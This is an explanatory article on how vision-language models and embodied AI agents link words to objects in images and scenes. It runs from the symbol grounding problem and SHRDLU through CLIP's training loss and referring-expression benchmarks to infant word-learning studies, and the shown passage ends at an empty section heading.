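# How embodied AI agents connect words to objects and answer questions about the places they explore

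## What it means for a word to be grounded

Grounding is the link between a word or phrase and the thing it refers to. In artificial intelligence, researchers usually say a system has grounded the word "mug" in a scene if changing the scene or the word changes what the system says or does accordingly. This condition matters most for embodied agents, which perceive a real or simulated world from a position inside it and change what they perceive by acting. Examples include household robots and programs that steer characters through simulated buildings.

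Suppose someone tells a robot, "Bring me the mug next to the kettle." The robot needs to know what the words mean, so that it counts both the chipped blue mug and the steel one as mugs, but not the measuring jug. It also needs to identify the one object the speaker has in mind. "The mug next to the kettle" is a referring expression, a phrase meant to single out one object, and that object is its referent. If there are three mugs on the worktop, knowing what a mug is isn't enough to choose the right one. The robot then needs the mug's position relative to its own arm, and the mug may well be in a room that its camera has not yet shown. "Bring" calls for a sequence of movements that ends at the speaker. Finally, the robot has to check that its gripper closed on the mug and that it was the right mug.

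Success on a whole task is weak evidence that an agent has grounded each part of the instruction. In a kitchen with only one mug, a robot told to bring the mug next to the kettle could ignore "next to the kettle" and still bring the right one. Researchers call this a shortcut, a regularity in the training or test data that lets an agent answer or act correctly without the intended ability. Much of the work on grounding consists of finding and removing shortcuts.

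### Words defined by other words

The standard statement of the underlying problem is *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990). It considers programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules that respond only to the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the output as being about horses or mugs, but they supply that interpretation themselves. Harnad compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more entries and never to an actual horse. This might just be feasible for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since codebreakers do something similar by relying on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning a first language, even with the entire body of Chinese literature.

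Harnad proposed tying a basic set of words to something other than words. An "iconic representation" is an analog copy of the pattern an object casts on the senses, and it is enough to tell whether two horses look alike. A "categorical representation" keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The name "horse" attaches to the categorical representation, and other words can then inherit their grounding from words like it. Someone who can identify horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognize a zebra on first seeing one. Harnad suggested finding the right features with neural networks trained on examples paired with names, which is roughly how most later systems work.

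Learning names from examples faces a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised in 1960. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains it in detail. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator guesses that it means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" in front of other rabbits, where the speaker agrees, and in front of an owl, where he does not. But "undetached rabbit-part" and "time-slice of a rabbit" fit the evidence just as well, because rabbit parts and time-slices are present whenever a rabbit is. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, so the problem is not just that the translator lacks evidence. Philosophers still dispute the argument, and *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) lists proposed counterexamples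 and attempts to repair the argument.

Quine's exotic alternative meanings don't matter to someone building a robot, because a robot that fetches undetached mug-parts also fetches a mug. More ordinary alternatives do matter. If every mug in the training pictures stands on a breakfast table, "mug" could equally mean "thing with a handle" or "thing beside a plate". More pictures of the same kind won't rule out these meanings, so the robot needs contrasting examples. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent told to pick the pink striped ladder. No single word of the instruction is enough to find it, because the rooms also hold a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. The agent is penalized for picking any of these.

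### Writing the meanings in by hand

Early researchers avoided the learning problem by supplying the meanings themselves. The best-known result is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It displayed a simulated table with blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot hand, and accepted typed English. Winograd (1973) explains in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that the program stored its world as a list of facts, such as "B1 is a block", "B1 is red" and "B1 supports B2". Its dictionary defined a cube as a block with equal dimensions. SHRDLU turned the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into a small search program that chose a block, checked that it was red and had equal sides, looked for a pyramid, and checked that the block supported it. If any step failed, the search went back and tried another block.

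Within that world, SHRDLU could handle much of what the mug request requires. When told to "grasp the pyramid" in a scene with three, it printed "I don't understand which pyramid you mean". Three sentences later it accepted a question about "the pyramid", because its previous answer had mentioned a particular one. It could also learn new words. Winograd typed that a "steeple" was a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then told the program to build one, and it did. His definition has the same form as Harnad's definition of a zebra.

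"Zebra" ultimately rests on detectors that respond to horses, whereas "steeple" rests on entries that a programmer typed. SHRDLU had no camera, and its scene was a symbolic description in which every object was already labelled. Winograd deliberately chose a small world to study how grammar, meaning and reasoning about a situation work together, but extending the program to a real kitchen would require someone to write a definition for every word and a label for every object. Hermann and colleagues take SHRDLU as their point of departure because they wanted a system that learned the connection between words and things from pixels instead.

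### How a network joins an image to a sentence

The usual starting point today is a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes a common template with a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into a grid of small square patches and computes a vector for each one, a list of numbers that represents the patch in the context of its surroundings. The connector converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the format the language model uses for text. A token is any unit the network processes, such as a piece of a word or a piece of an image.

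*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 models turn an image into 256 visual tokens for the language model. They divide an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels square, then average neighbouring patches to make a 16 by 16 grid of tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, so a mug 110 pixels across fills about four tokens, and its handle perhaps part of one. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) points out that each token still corresponds to a particular part of the original image.

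A model connects words to image patches through attention, which lets one token draw information from others. Each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the token for "mug", the model multiplies its query with the key of every token it can draw from, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by a constant that keeps them in a workable range, then applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The new content for "mug" is the weighted average of the values. If the scaled scores are 3 for a patch showing the mug, 1 for a patch showing the kettle and 0 for a patch of bare worktop, the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so most of the new content comes from the mug patch. The model repeats this over many layers, with several sets of queries and keys in parallel. Training adjusts the numbers that generate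 them, so nobody has to write a rule linking the word "mug" to mugs.

Most current VLMs put the visual tokens and the text tokens into one sequence, image first. *Counting Circuits* (2026) gives the usual attention formula, which includes a mask that stops each token from using information from later ones. The text tokens can therefore use information from the image, but the image tokens cannot use information from the text, so the network processes the image the same way whatever question follows. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the main alternative, cross-attention, which keeps the text in its own sequence and uses separate layers to bring in information from the visual tokens. Flamingo, an earlier VLM, used this design to add vision to a language model while leaving most of that model's parameters unchanged.

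Either way, the architecture gives the model access to the picture but doesn't make the model use it. The usual training objective rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the correct next word, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that this objective includes no incentive to preserve image content in the visual tokens. When the text alone makes the next word likely (kettles are usually in kitchens), a model can do well on this objective while using the image very little.

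### The agent's loop

An embodied agent has to decide where to look, whereas a VLM answering a question about a photograph receives all its evidence at once, in a view the photographer chose. In the simulation that Hermann and colleagues built, the agent receives at each step its current view and a written instruction, such as to pick the red object next to the green object. Its network computes a probability for each available movement, and the simulator carries out the selected one, which produces the view for the next step. The target may be in another room, so finding it can take hundreds of actions, each dependent on the earlier ones.

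In a closed loop, each action determines what the agent sees next. A request for a mug becomes a cycle of turning, driving, reaching and comparing. The next image also lets the agent check whether it succeeded. If the gripper closed on air, the image shows the mug still beside the kettle, though this helps only if the system's next action depends on that image. Two kinds of system combine the loop with a pretrained vision-language model (VLM). A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output robot movements. Embodied question answering (EQA) systems answer questions about a place from first-person observations, often after exploring to find the evidence. For example, if someone asks from the next room whether the kettle is on, the agent may have to find the kettle first.

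### Three claims under one word

A claim that a system has grounded language can mean any of three things. The most modest is that the system can locate what a phrase refers to. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit use "visual grounding" in roughly this sense, for the ability to find the objects or regions that a description or instruction concerns. To test this ability, researchers give the system an image and a phrase, ask for a box around the object, and compare the box with the correct one. The classic version of the test assumes that every phrase fits exactly one object. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit note that this assumption often fails in real scenes, and newer tests include phrases that fit several objects or none. These cases matter for an agent because the person speaking to it may be wrong about where a mug is.

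A stronger claim is that the referent controls the answer or the action. Correct responses alone cannot establish this because, as Winograd (1974) pointed out in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, a good-looking response may come from a special-purpose trick. His example was ELIZA, a program that answered any sentence of the form "I am ..." by asking how long the person had been that way, and would do the same with "I am therefore I think". Testing for control requires an intervention. If a robot is told to fetch the mug beside the kettle, an experimenter can move the kettle beside a different mug and see whether the robot's target changes, or keep the scene the same and replace "mug" with "bowl" in the instruction. Withholding the images gives a blind baseline, the score that a system reaches by guessing from the text.

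A model can locate objects in an image without those locations controlling the text it produces. Some researchers have argued that training a model to point at objects makes it invent fewer of them, but Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite later work that found no causal relationship between the two, either in answers to questions about images or in captions.

The most ambitious claim is that the system's words have meaning independently of anyone's interpretation. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five uses of "grounding", which connect a word to things in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding, or to a store of facts. They argue that only the first answers Harnad's problem, which neural networks also face even though they compute with vectors instead of symbols. They also think Harnad's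 own solution falls short, because linking "horse" to an image of a horse links one internal representation to another without explaining what connects the image to horses. Their own answer appeals to a system's causal history. On their account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, which puts them on one side of a continuing dispute over whether text alone can give words meaning.

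Benchmark scores cannot show which of such theories is right. Locating tests and interventions provide evidence about behaviour, but how much that evidence counts depends on the theory. Harnad gave it a great deal of weight. He asked whether a system that met his formal definition of a symbol system could also discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, though he conceded that even full success would not guarantee subjective meaning. He also noted that, strictly speaking, symbol grounding is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general, since a useful machine does not need intrinsic meaning, although he expected robotics and machine vision to perform better with it.

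## Linking phrases to regions of an image

A system that links phrases to image regions takes an image and a phrase and returns the part of the image that the phrase refers to, as a box, a point or a set of pixels. Few such systems learn to do this from scratch. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit note that most vision-language models reuse an image encoder trained on the easier problem of matching captions to pictures.

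### Matching whole images with captions

These encoders usually come from CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a single vector of length one. The similarity of an image and a caption is the dot product of their vectors, which is high when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Training adjusts both encoders on batches of image–caption pairs from the web so that each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in its batch.

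*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) writes the loss out in full. If s(i,j) is the similarity of image i and caption j, then the loss for image i is

−ln [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The temperature τ is a small positive number that magnifies differences between similarities. The expression in brackets is the softmax probability that the model assigns to the right caption, so the loss is near zero when that probability is near one. A matching loss starts from each caption and sums over the images. The training loss is the average of the two across the batch.

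Suppose a batch holds photographs of a mug, a kettle and a bowl, and τ is 0.1. Partway through training, the similarities might look like this:

| | "a mug on a table" | "a kettle on a stove" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug photo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Kettle photo | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Bowl photo | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Dividing the first row by 0.1 gives 3, 1 and 2, and their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4. The right caption for the mug photo gets a probability of 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, which gives a loss of 0.41. For the kettle photo, the probability is 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. The bowl photo is as similar to the mug caption as to its own, so its right caption gets only 0.42 and its loss is 0.86. These three losses average 0.45. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.41, 0.09 and 0.76, which average 0.42, so the loss for the batch is about 0.43. A model that gave every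 pair the same similarity would have a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. The next update mainly needs to raise the bowl photo's similarity to the soup caption and lower its similarity to the mug caption.

This calculation matches whole images with whole captions and doesn't use individual regions of the image. Links between the word "mug" and the patches that show a mug can still form, but only as a by-product.

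### Which colour belongs to which object

If the mug photo's caption is "a red mug beside a blue bowl", the model can get a loss near zero by detecting the mug alone, as long as no other caption in the batch mentions one. It has to link "red" to the mug only if the batch also contains a caption like "a blue mug beside a red bowl", which a batch drawn at random from the web rarely does. In the worked example, adding this swapped caption with the same similarity as the true one (0.3) cuts the mug photo's probability from 0.67 to 0.40 and raises its loss from 0.41 to 0.92. To bring the loss back down, the model has to tell the two captions apart.

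Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether models trained this way had learned the difference. In many of the test's more than 50,000 cases, the model sees a picture and chooses between a correct caption and a rearranged one, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP assigned attributes to the right objects in 62% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and it was close to chance on relations. BLIP, another vision-language model, reached 88% on attributes but gave an 81% probability to "the grass is eating the horse".

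Yuksekgonul and colleagues also investigated why standard tests had missed the problem. In two image-caption matching datasets, they shuffled the words of every caption and, separately, cut the images into pieces and rearranged them. Most models lost only a little accuracy, so a model can match images with captions well while ignoring how words and objects are arranged. When the researchers added captions with swapped words and very similar images to the training batches, the models became considerably better at relations and attributes.

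CLIP's image and text vectors each contain the pairing of colours and objects, but the comparison between the two vectors loses it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, confirmed that CLIP chooses between colour-swapped captions at close to chance, with accuracies of 0.50 to 0.56 on three synthetic datasets. They then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vector alone to name the colour of a given object in a scene with two objects. On rendered scenes of plain shapes, it was right 96% of the time for combinations of colour and object that were not in its training data. The same test on CLIP's text vectors gave 100%. A linear transformation of the text vectors, trained with swapped captions, recovered much of what the comparison had lost. A VLM passes the image encoder's patch vectors to a language model instead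 of making this comparison, so CLIP's poor matching need not carry over to it.

### Scoring phrases against candidate regions

A conventional detector proposes regions of an image and gives each one a label from a fixed list. *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training* (2021) introduced GLIP, a detector that receives the list as text. The network computes a vector for each candidate region and each word, then scores every region against every word. If a user replaces the list "mug, kettle, bowl" with a sentence, the same network finds the regions that match the phrases in it. Training raises the score between a region and the words that describe it, much as CLIP's training does for pictures and captions, but it needs examples in which a person or a model has already linked boxes to words.

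*Grounding DINO* (2023) describes a widely used successor. Its input is an image and a text, and its output is a set of boxes, each with a phrase from the text. The steps are as follows:

1. Two separate networks compute features for the image and for the text.
2. A "feature enhancer" lets the two sets of features exchange information.
3. A selection step uses the text to pick the image features that will serve as starting points for candidate objects.
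4. A decoder refines each candidate by drawing repeatedly on both the image and the text.
5. The network predicts a box for each candidate and extracts the phrase that goes with it.

Given a picture of a cat on a table and a text that mentions both, Grounding DINO returns one box labelled "cat" and another labelled "table". When the text is a referring expression, the highest-scoring box counts as the answer.

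Matching regions to words works well when a phrase names one thing, but it can fail when the phrase relates one object to another. In "the mug next to the kettle", the kettle matches the word "kettle" as closely as any mug matches "mug", and every mug on the worktop matches "mug" about equally well. To choose the right mug, the model has to score each region partly by what lies beside it. The layers that mix image and text could learn to do this, but training on short phrases that name a single object does little to teach it.

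### Writing coordinates as text

A VLM can give an object's location without candidate regions by writing the coordinates as text. Given the image tokens and an instruction to locate the mug next to the kettle, it writes something like (142, 67, 298, 134), the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box. A point needs only two numbers. The language model has read the whole phrase before it writes the first digit, and it can compare the possible objects in words beforehand.

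Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit describe two ways to write coordinates. Some models divide each axis into a fixed number of bins and have a special token for each bin. With 100 bins across an image 1,000 pixels wide, each bin covers 10 pixels. Other models write ordinary digits, which are more precise. The language model has also already learned from text that 143 comes after 142, whereas new bin tokens start out with no meaning. The available evidence favours digits, but nobody has compared the two formats in depth. One drawback of digits is that the model represents "3" the same way whether it is counting mugs or writing part of a coordinate.

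Models also differ in how they write positions in an image. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ref-Adv* that Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM from Alibaba, uses pixels, while others use a fraction of the image's size on a fixed scale. A tester who ignores this difference will record correct answers as misses.

Some VLMs have little training in writing coordinates. For these models, researchers can use a method called Set-of-Marks. A separate segmentation program outlines the objects in the image and prints a number on each, and the VLM only has to answer with the number of the object it chooses. The segmentation program determines how tightly the box fits the object. Dong and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way.

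### Marking the pixels

A mask marks each pixel as part of what the phrase refers to or not. In a common design, a network processes the phrase and passes a vector to a mask decoder, which compares it with a feature for each location in the image and marks the locations that match well enough. *CoT Referring* (2025) extends this idea to phrases that take several steps to interpret, using training examples that link each important noun to its own mask. For "the mug next to the kettle", such an example would mark both the mug and the kettle, so a wrong answer can be traced to the step that failed.

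Masks are most useful for parts and irregular shapes. A looped mug handle might fill only 40% of the smallest box around it, and a robot that aimed for the centre of that box would close its gripper on the empty space inside the loop.

### Measuring whether a box is right

Researchers compare a predicted box with the true one using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right and 10 pixels too low. The boxes share 80 × 90 = 7,200 square pixels and cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,200 = 12,800 square pixels, so the IoU is 0.56.

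By convention, a prediction counts as correct if its IoU reaches 0.5. This threshold allows for reasonable disagreement about where an object's edges are, and a box that passes is usually on the right object, but the standard is loose for a robot. A box of the right size can be off sideways by a third of its width and still pass, and so can a box that contains the whole object and an equal area of background. A threshold of 0.75 reduces the permitted sideways error to about a seventh of the width, and 0.9 reduces it to about a twentieth.

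Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the threshold for counting a box as correct. *FORUM* (Sato, Sanda and colleagues, 2026) tested Nemotron Omni, a VLM from Nvidia, which found the right object in 51.5% of difficult cases at a threshold of 0.5 but in only 3.6% at 0.9. The model often located the object roughly but drew a poor box around it.

### The standard test sets

For about a decade, researchers have measured this ability mainly on three collections of phrases about everyday photographs, which *LaMER* (2026) summarizes. The phrases in RefCOCO come from a two-player game in which one person describes an object and the other has to identify it, which encourages short phrases with just enough detail. RefCOCO+ uses the same procedure but forbids location words such as "left", so its phrases depend on appearance. RefCOCOg has longer descriptions. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ have separate test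 portions for people and for all other objects.

| Collection | Phrases | Images | Words per phrase | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 142,210 | 19,994 | 3.5 | 92.7% |
| RefCOCO+ | 141,564 | 19,992 | 3.5 | 88.9% |
| RefCOCOg | 95,010 | 25,799 | 8.4 | 89.9% |
| Ref-Adv | 5,000 | 2,833 | 11.5 | 58.3% |

The accuracies come from Dong and colleagues, who created Ref-Adv because the older collections no longer separated strong models from weak ones. *RefBench-PRO* (2025) also describes scores on RefCOCO as close to saturation. Annotation mistakes probably account for some of the remaining errors, since *CoT Referring* removed images known to have them before reusing the data. In tests by Sato and colleagues, the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B reached 91.8% on the people in RefCOCO+ and 79.3% on its other objects, so there is still some room to improve on the kinds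 of objects a household robot would fetch.

High scores on the older datasets overstate how well models use phrases to find objects, partly because an image often has few objects that could be confused with the right one. *SaFiRe* (2025) reports an average of 1.6 other objects of the same category per image in RefCOCOg. When Dong and colleagues replaced every phrase in RefCOCO with "the one", Qwen2.5-VL-72B still found 35% of the objects.

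In Ref-Adv, each image has at least two other objects of the target's category, and at least one of them fits part of the phrase. GPT-4o wrote most of the phrases, with instructions to include no more detail than necessary. Three people checked each phrase and kept only 18.7% of the machine-written ones. GPT-4o scored highest of 13 models on Ref-Adv, with 63.7%, using numbered marks and step-by-step reasoning. On a public subset of 1,142 cases, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored highest among the single models that Dong and colleagues report, with 68.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and 34.2% at 0.9. Grounding DINO scored 19.7% on the same cases at the 0.5 threshold, according to Sato and colleagues, who attribute the result to language more complex than the model was built for.

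### Why some phrases are harder than names

A system can check whether a region shows a mug using only that region and one word, but to check a relation it needs at least two regions and the order of the words, because "the mug behind the kettle" and "the kettle behind the mug" contain the same words and pick out different objects. Dong and colleagues tested how much word order matters by scrambling each phrase. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 82.8% on RefCOCO, so most RefCOCO phrases are still solvable without word order. On Ref-Adv it fell from 58.3% to 41.5%, a loss of more than a quarter of its correct answers.

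When an image contains several similar objects, such as eight mugs, the system has to check every part of the phrase against each one, and the detail that identifies the right one may cover a small part of one image token. On Ref-Adv's public subset, Qwen3.5-397B found 70.1% of the objects when the image had two or three similar objects besides the target, and 56.6% when it had seven or more.

Sampling the same model again does not reliably reveal these mistakes. Sato and colleagues asked one model for eight answers per phrase and compared them with the answers of two unrelated models. When the first model was consistent, it was right 85% of the time if at least one other model agreed with it, but only a third of the time in the 39 cases where neither did. The difference matters for a robot that must decide whether to act or to ask which mug the speaker means. Combining three models by majority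 vote raised accuracy slightly, to 69.8%. In most of the remaining failures, none of the three had found the object.

On Ref-Adv's public subset, Qwen3.6-35B scored higher on negated phrases (57.5) than on the others (48.7), averaged over the three IoU thresholds. Negation should in principle be difficult for any system that matches words with regions, because the word "blue" in "the mug that is not blue" draws attention to the wrong mug. The negated phrases may come with easier pictures, since Ref-Adv creates them by denying a feature of the most similar rival object, but the result does not support the idea that negation defeats current VLMs in general.

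Counting is harder than naming because the system must find every instance without counting any twice, and recognize when there are none. In *EPIC-Bench*, Shan, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that leading VLMs count almost as well as people when exactly one object fits the description, but much worse when none or several do. They suspect this is because training datasets such as RefCOCO assume one target per phrase. Four of the five models they compared counted slightly better when they also had to draw boxes around the objects.

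### Images from a robot's position

People took the photographs in RefCOCO to show something interesting, whereas a robot's camera shows clutter, objects cut off by the frame, and often the robot's own arm. To get closer to these conditions, Shan and colleagues built EPIC-Bench from 25 public datasets, mixing robot and first-person footage with indoor scenes and ordinary photographs. Its 6,661 cases cover 23 tasks that follow the stages of an errand. The model first has to locate objects by colour, material, position, state or part, then find floor that a robot could cross, draw a path, and recognize the same object from another viewpoint. Finally, it has to identify where to grip or use an object, which objects touch each other, and where something could be put down.

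The models return boxes, points or counts in a fixed format. For most tasks, Shan and colleagues fill in the predicted box and compute its IoU with a mask that annotators corrected by hand. They then combine this with a score for the count or for whether the action is feasible. Of the 89 model variants they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 54.8 out of 100, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 50.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.2. The best of the models built specifically for robots, RoboBrain2-32B, reached 39.3, which they attribute mainly to the small size of such models.

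The weakest results came from affordance regions, the parts of an object that a given action requires, such as the handle for lifting a pan. Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.4 on these, against 70.8 for drawing paths. The measure accounts for part of the low score, because a perfectly placed box earns an IoU of only 0.4 if the handle fills 40% of it. But it doesn't explain the differences between models. Scores rose quickly from one version to the next, from 8.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 8.7 for GPT-5.4 to 24.6 for GPT-5.5.

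Shan and colleagues also tried to separate finding the relevant object from working out what to do with it. In four of the navigation and manipulation tasks, the model normally receives a second copy of the image with the relevant object or area highlighted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.4 with the highlighting and 34.0 without it. Locating the object therefore accounts for some of the difficulty, but the model still missed more than half of the available score when given the location.

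In *Embodied3DBench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how well models describe a scene with how well they locate things and plan movements in it. They rendered simulated tabletop scenes with a robot and generated about 21,000 questions, with exact answers taken from the simulator. Some ask whether a book is to the left or right of a toy, or how far a battery is from the camera. Others ask for a box or point on an object or part, the matching point in another view, the direction in which to pull a drawer, a path for the gripper, or the best place to grasp a toy bus. Most tasks have a version in image coordinates and a three-dimensional version, in which the model must judge depth from pictures to give positions in metres.

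The 13 models that they tested date from 2025 or earlier. On the direction of one object from another, GPT-5 scored 88.7. On grasp points it scored 66.2 in the image and 57.0 in three dimensions. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the direction score is the percentage of correct choices, while the grasp score is a formula that converts distance from the correct point into a number from 0 to 100. The scores of people who took the same test make a fairer yardstick:

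| Task | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B after extra training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations and distances | 77.7 | 65.2 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Grasp point in the image | 66.2 | 84.9 | 89.0 | 84.8 |
| Grasp point in three dimensions | 57.0 | 39.4 | 89.3 | 70.2 |

GPT-5 did slightly better than people at describing where things are and clearly worse at saying where to take hold of them. The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B had nearly the opposite profile in the image, where it matched people on grasp points, but it fell far behind them in three dimensions. A model can therefore be better at describing relations than at pointing to a place for the gripper, or the reverse, and this seems to depend on what it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors and found that 36% involved picking the wrong object or part, 29% were errors of position in three dimensions, and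 20% were errors of position in the image. Showing GPT-5 extra views of the scene improved its scores by less than three points on each task they tried.

Extra training on 1.3 million questions from the same simulation process raised Qwen3-VL-4B's three-dimensional grasp score from 39.4 to 89.3, well above the human score. This may be because the test accepts only the place where the simulated gripper closed, though a gripper could hold a toy bus in many places. A person who chooses another workable spot loses marks, while a model that has seen many examples can learn where the simulator tends to grip. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model judges depth and position accurately, but weaker evidence that a real robot would keep hold of the bus.

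Zhang and colleagues ran one small test of whether models that are better at locating things also act better. They built two versions of a model that controls a simulated robot arm, one on Qwen3-VL-4B and one on InternVL3.5-8B, which had scored lower on most of their tasks. The Qwen3-VL-4B version learned faster and completed more tasks. This result is consistent with a link between locating and acting but cannot establish one, because the test compared only two models, which differ in much besides their spatial understanding.

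## How word-object links form without labels

Detectors such as GLIP and Grounding DINO learn from image boxes that a person or another model has already matched to words, but children learn their first words without such labels. Adults talking around a child tend to name a thing more often when it is in view. Psychologists call learning from this pattern cross-situational word learning. Several groups have trained neural networks to test how much can be learned this way, and one has looked inside a network for the parts that link words to objects.

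### Three scenes and one word

Suppose a learner who knows no English hears "mug" in three kitchen scenes:

| Scene | Objects in view when someone says "mug" | Objects that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mug, kettle, bowl | mug, kettle, bowl |
| 2 | mug, kettle, spoon | mug, kettle |
| 3 | mug, bowl, spoon | mug |

Each scene on its own leaves three candidates, and any two scenes still share two objects. Only the mug appears in all three.

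Strict elimination fails when someone mentions an absent object. If an adult asks "Where's your mug?" when the kettle and the bowl are in view but the mug isn't, a learner who eliminates absent objects will permanently rule out the mug. A learner who instead counts how often each object is in view when the word is said now has three each for the mug, kettle and bowl, and a few more scenes will put the mug ahead again. But the worktop has the highest count because it was there every time. To rule it out, the learner also has to use the many occasions when the worktop is in view and nobody says "mug".

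People can learn words this way. *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023) reviews the experiments that followed two studies by Yu and Smith in 2007 and 2008. In a typical experiment, participants hear invented words while looking at several unfamiliar objects. No single trial shows which word goes with which object, and participants get no feedback. Both adults and infants of 12 and 14 months learned the pairings.

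Researchers have disagreed about how learners form these links. One account is that the learner gradually strengthens the links between a word and every object present, as in the counts above. Another, called propose-but-verify, is that the learner holds a single guess and replaces it when it fails. Early evidence favoured propose-but-verify, since participants who had picked the wrong object for a word were at chance the next time they heard it. But in later experiments, people found words they had previously failed to learn easier to learn than new ones, so they must have kept some partial knowledge. Roembke and colleagues conclude that a mixture of the two accounts fits best. They also caution that most experiments involve few words and test them straight after training.

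Outside the laboratory, what adults say often doesn't match what a child sees. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, analysed home videos filmed from the viewpoint of 19 children aged 5 to 36 months, which contain 325 hours of speech. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the frames recorded while it was spoken. To check the scores, they had 80 people match frames with utterances in sets of four, and people did better on the pairs that CLIP scored higher. Only 12.6% of adult utterances passed the threshold for a good match, with some families near 8% and others near 16%. Many of the rest were about absent things, such as cows in Ohio, or came from adults talking to each other. CLIP sometimes gave a high score to a poor match, such as "Should I get you a fork?" in a kitchen with no fork in sight, and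 low scores to some pairs that people could match.

### One child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn words from what one child saw and heard. They used head-camera recordings from the SAYCam collection, made when the child was between 6 and 25 months old. The 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking life over that period, contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

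Their model, CVCL, has an image encoder and a text encoder. They first trained the image encoder on the child's video without any words. They then froze most of it and trained the rest of the model with a contrastive loss like CLIP's, in which a frame and an utterance from the same moment count as a match. Mismatched pairs serve the same purpose as moments when the child sees the worktop and nobody says "mug". The text encoder has one vector for each word and averages them over the utterance, so word order makes no difference. The training included no labels for what was in a frame and no information that words can name things.

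In the main test, CVCL received a word and four frames from the child's recordings and chose the frame whose vector was closest to the word's. The test covered 22 categories, including ball, car, crib and stairs. CVCL was right 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When Vong and colleagues paired the training frames with randomly chosen utterances, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the score depends on words and sights occurring together. With an untrained image encoder, accuracy was 38.0%. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image–text pairs, reached only 66.7%.

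A classifier trained on thousands of hand-labelled frames did much better, at 81.6%. With 1% of those labels it scored 65.9%, still slightly above CVCL. From the number of examples each needed, Vong and colleagues estimated that one directly labelled example is as useful as at least seven from ordinary speech.

CVCL's mistakes show that co-occurrence cannot always determine which object a word refers to. The word "hand" came up mainly when the child was playing with sand, so the network linked "hand" to sand. Both words fitted the same pictures, and nothing in the recordings distinguished their meanings.

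The network did much worse on photographs of single objects against a white background. It averaged 34.7% over 64 categories and scored above 50% on only 16 of them, while CLIP scored 99.4% overall. Some of the drop comes from unfamiliar pictures and some from rarer words, such as "kayak", which had only three examples in the training data, compared with 481 for "ball". The word-object links the network learned were closely tied to how this child's surroundings looked.

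Vong and colleagues list several ways CVCL differs from a real child. Its input is still frames and text, so it gets no information about movement or tone of voice. It also learns passively, though it benefits from the child's decisions about where the camera pointed.

### Replications and a critique

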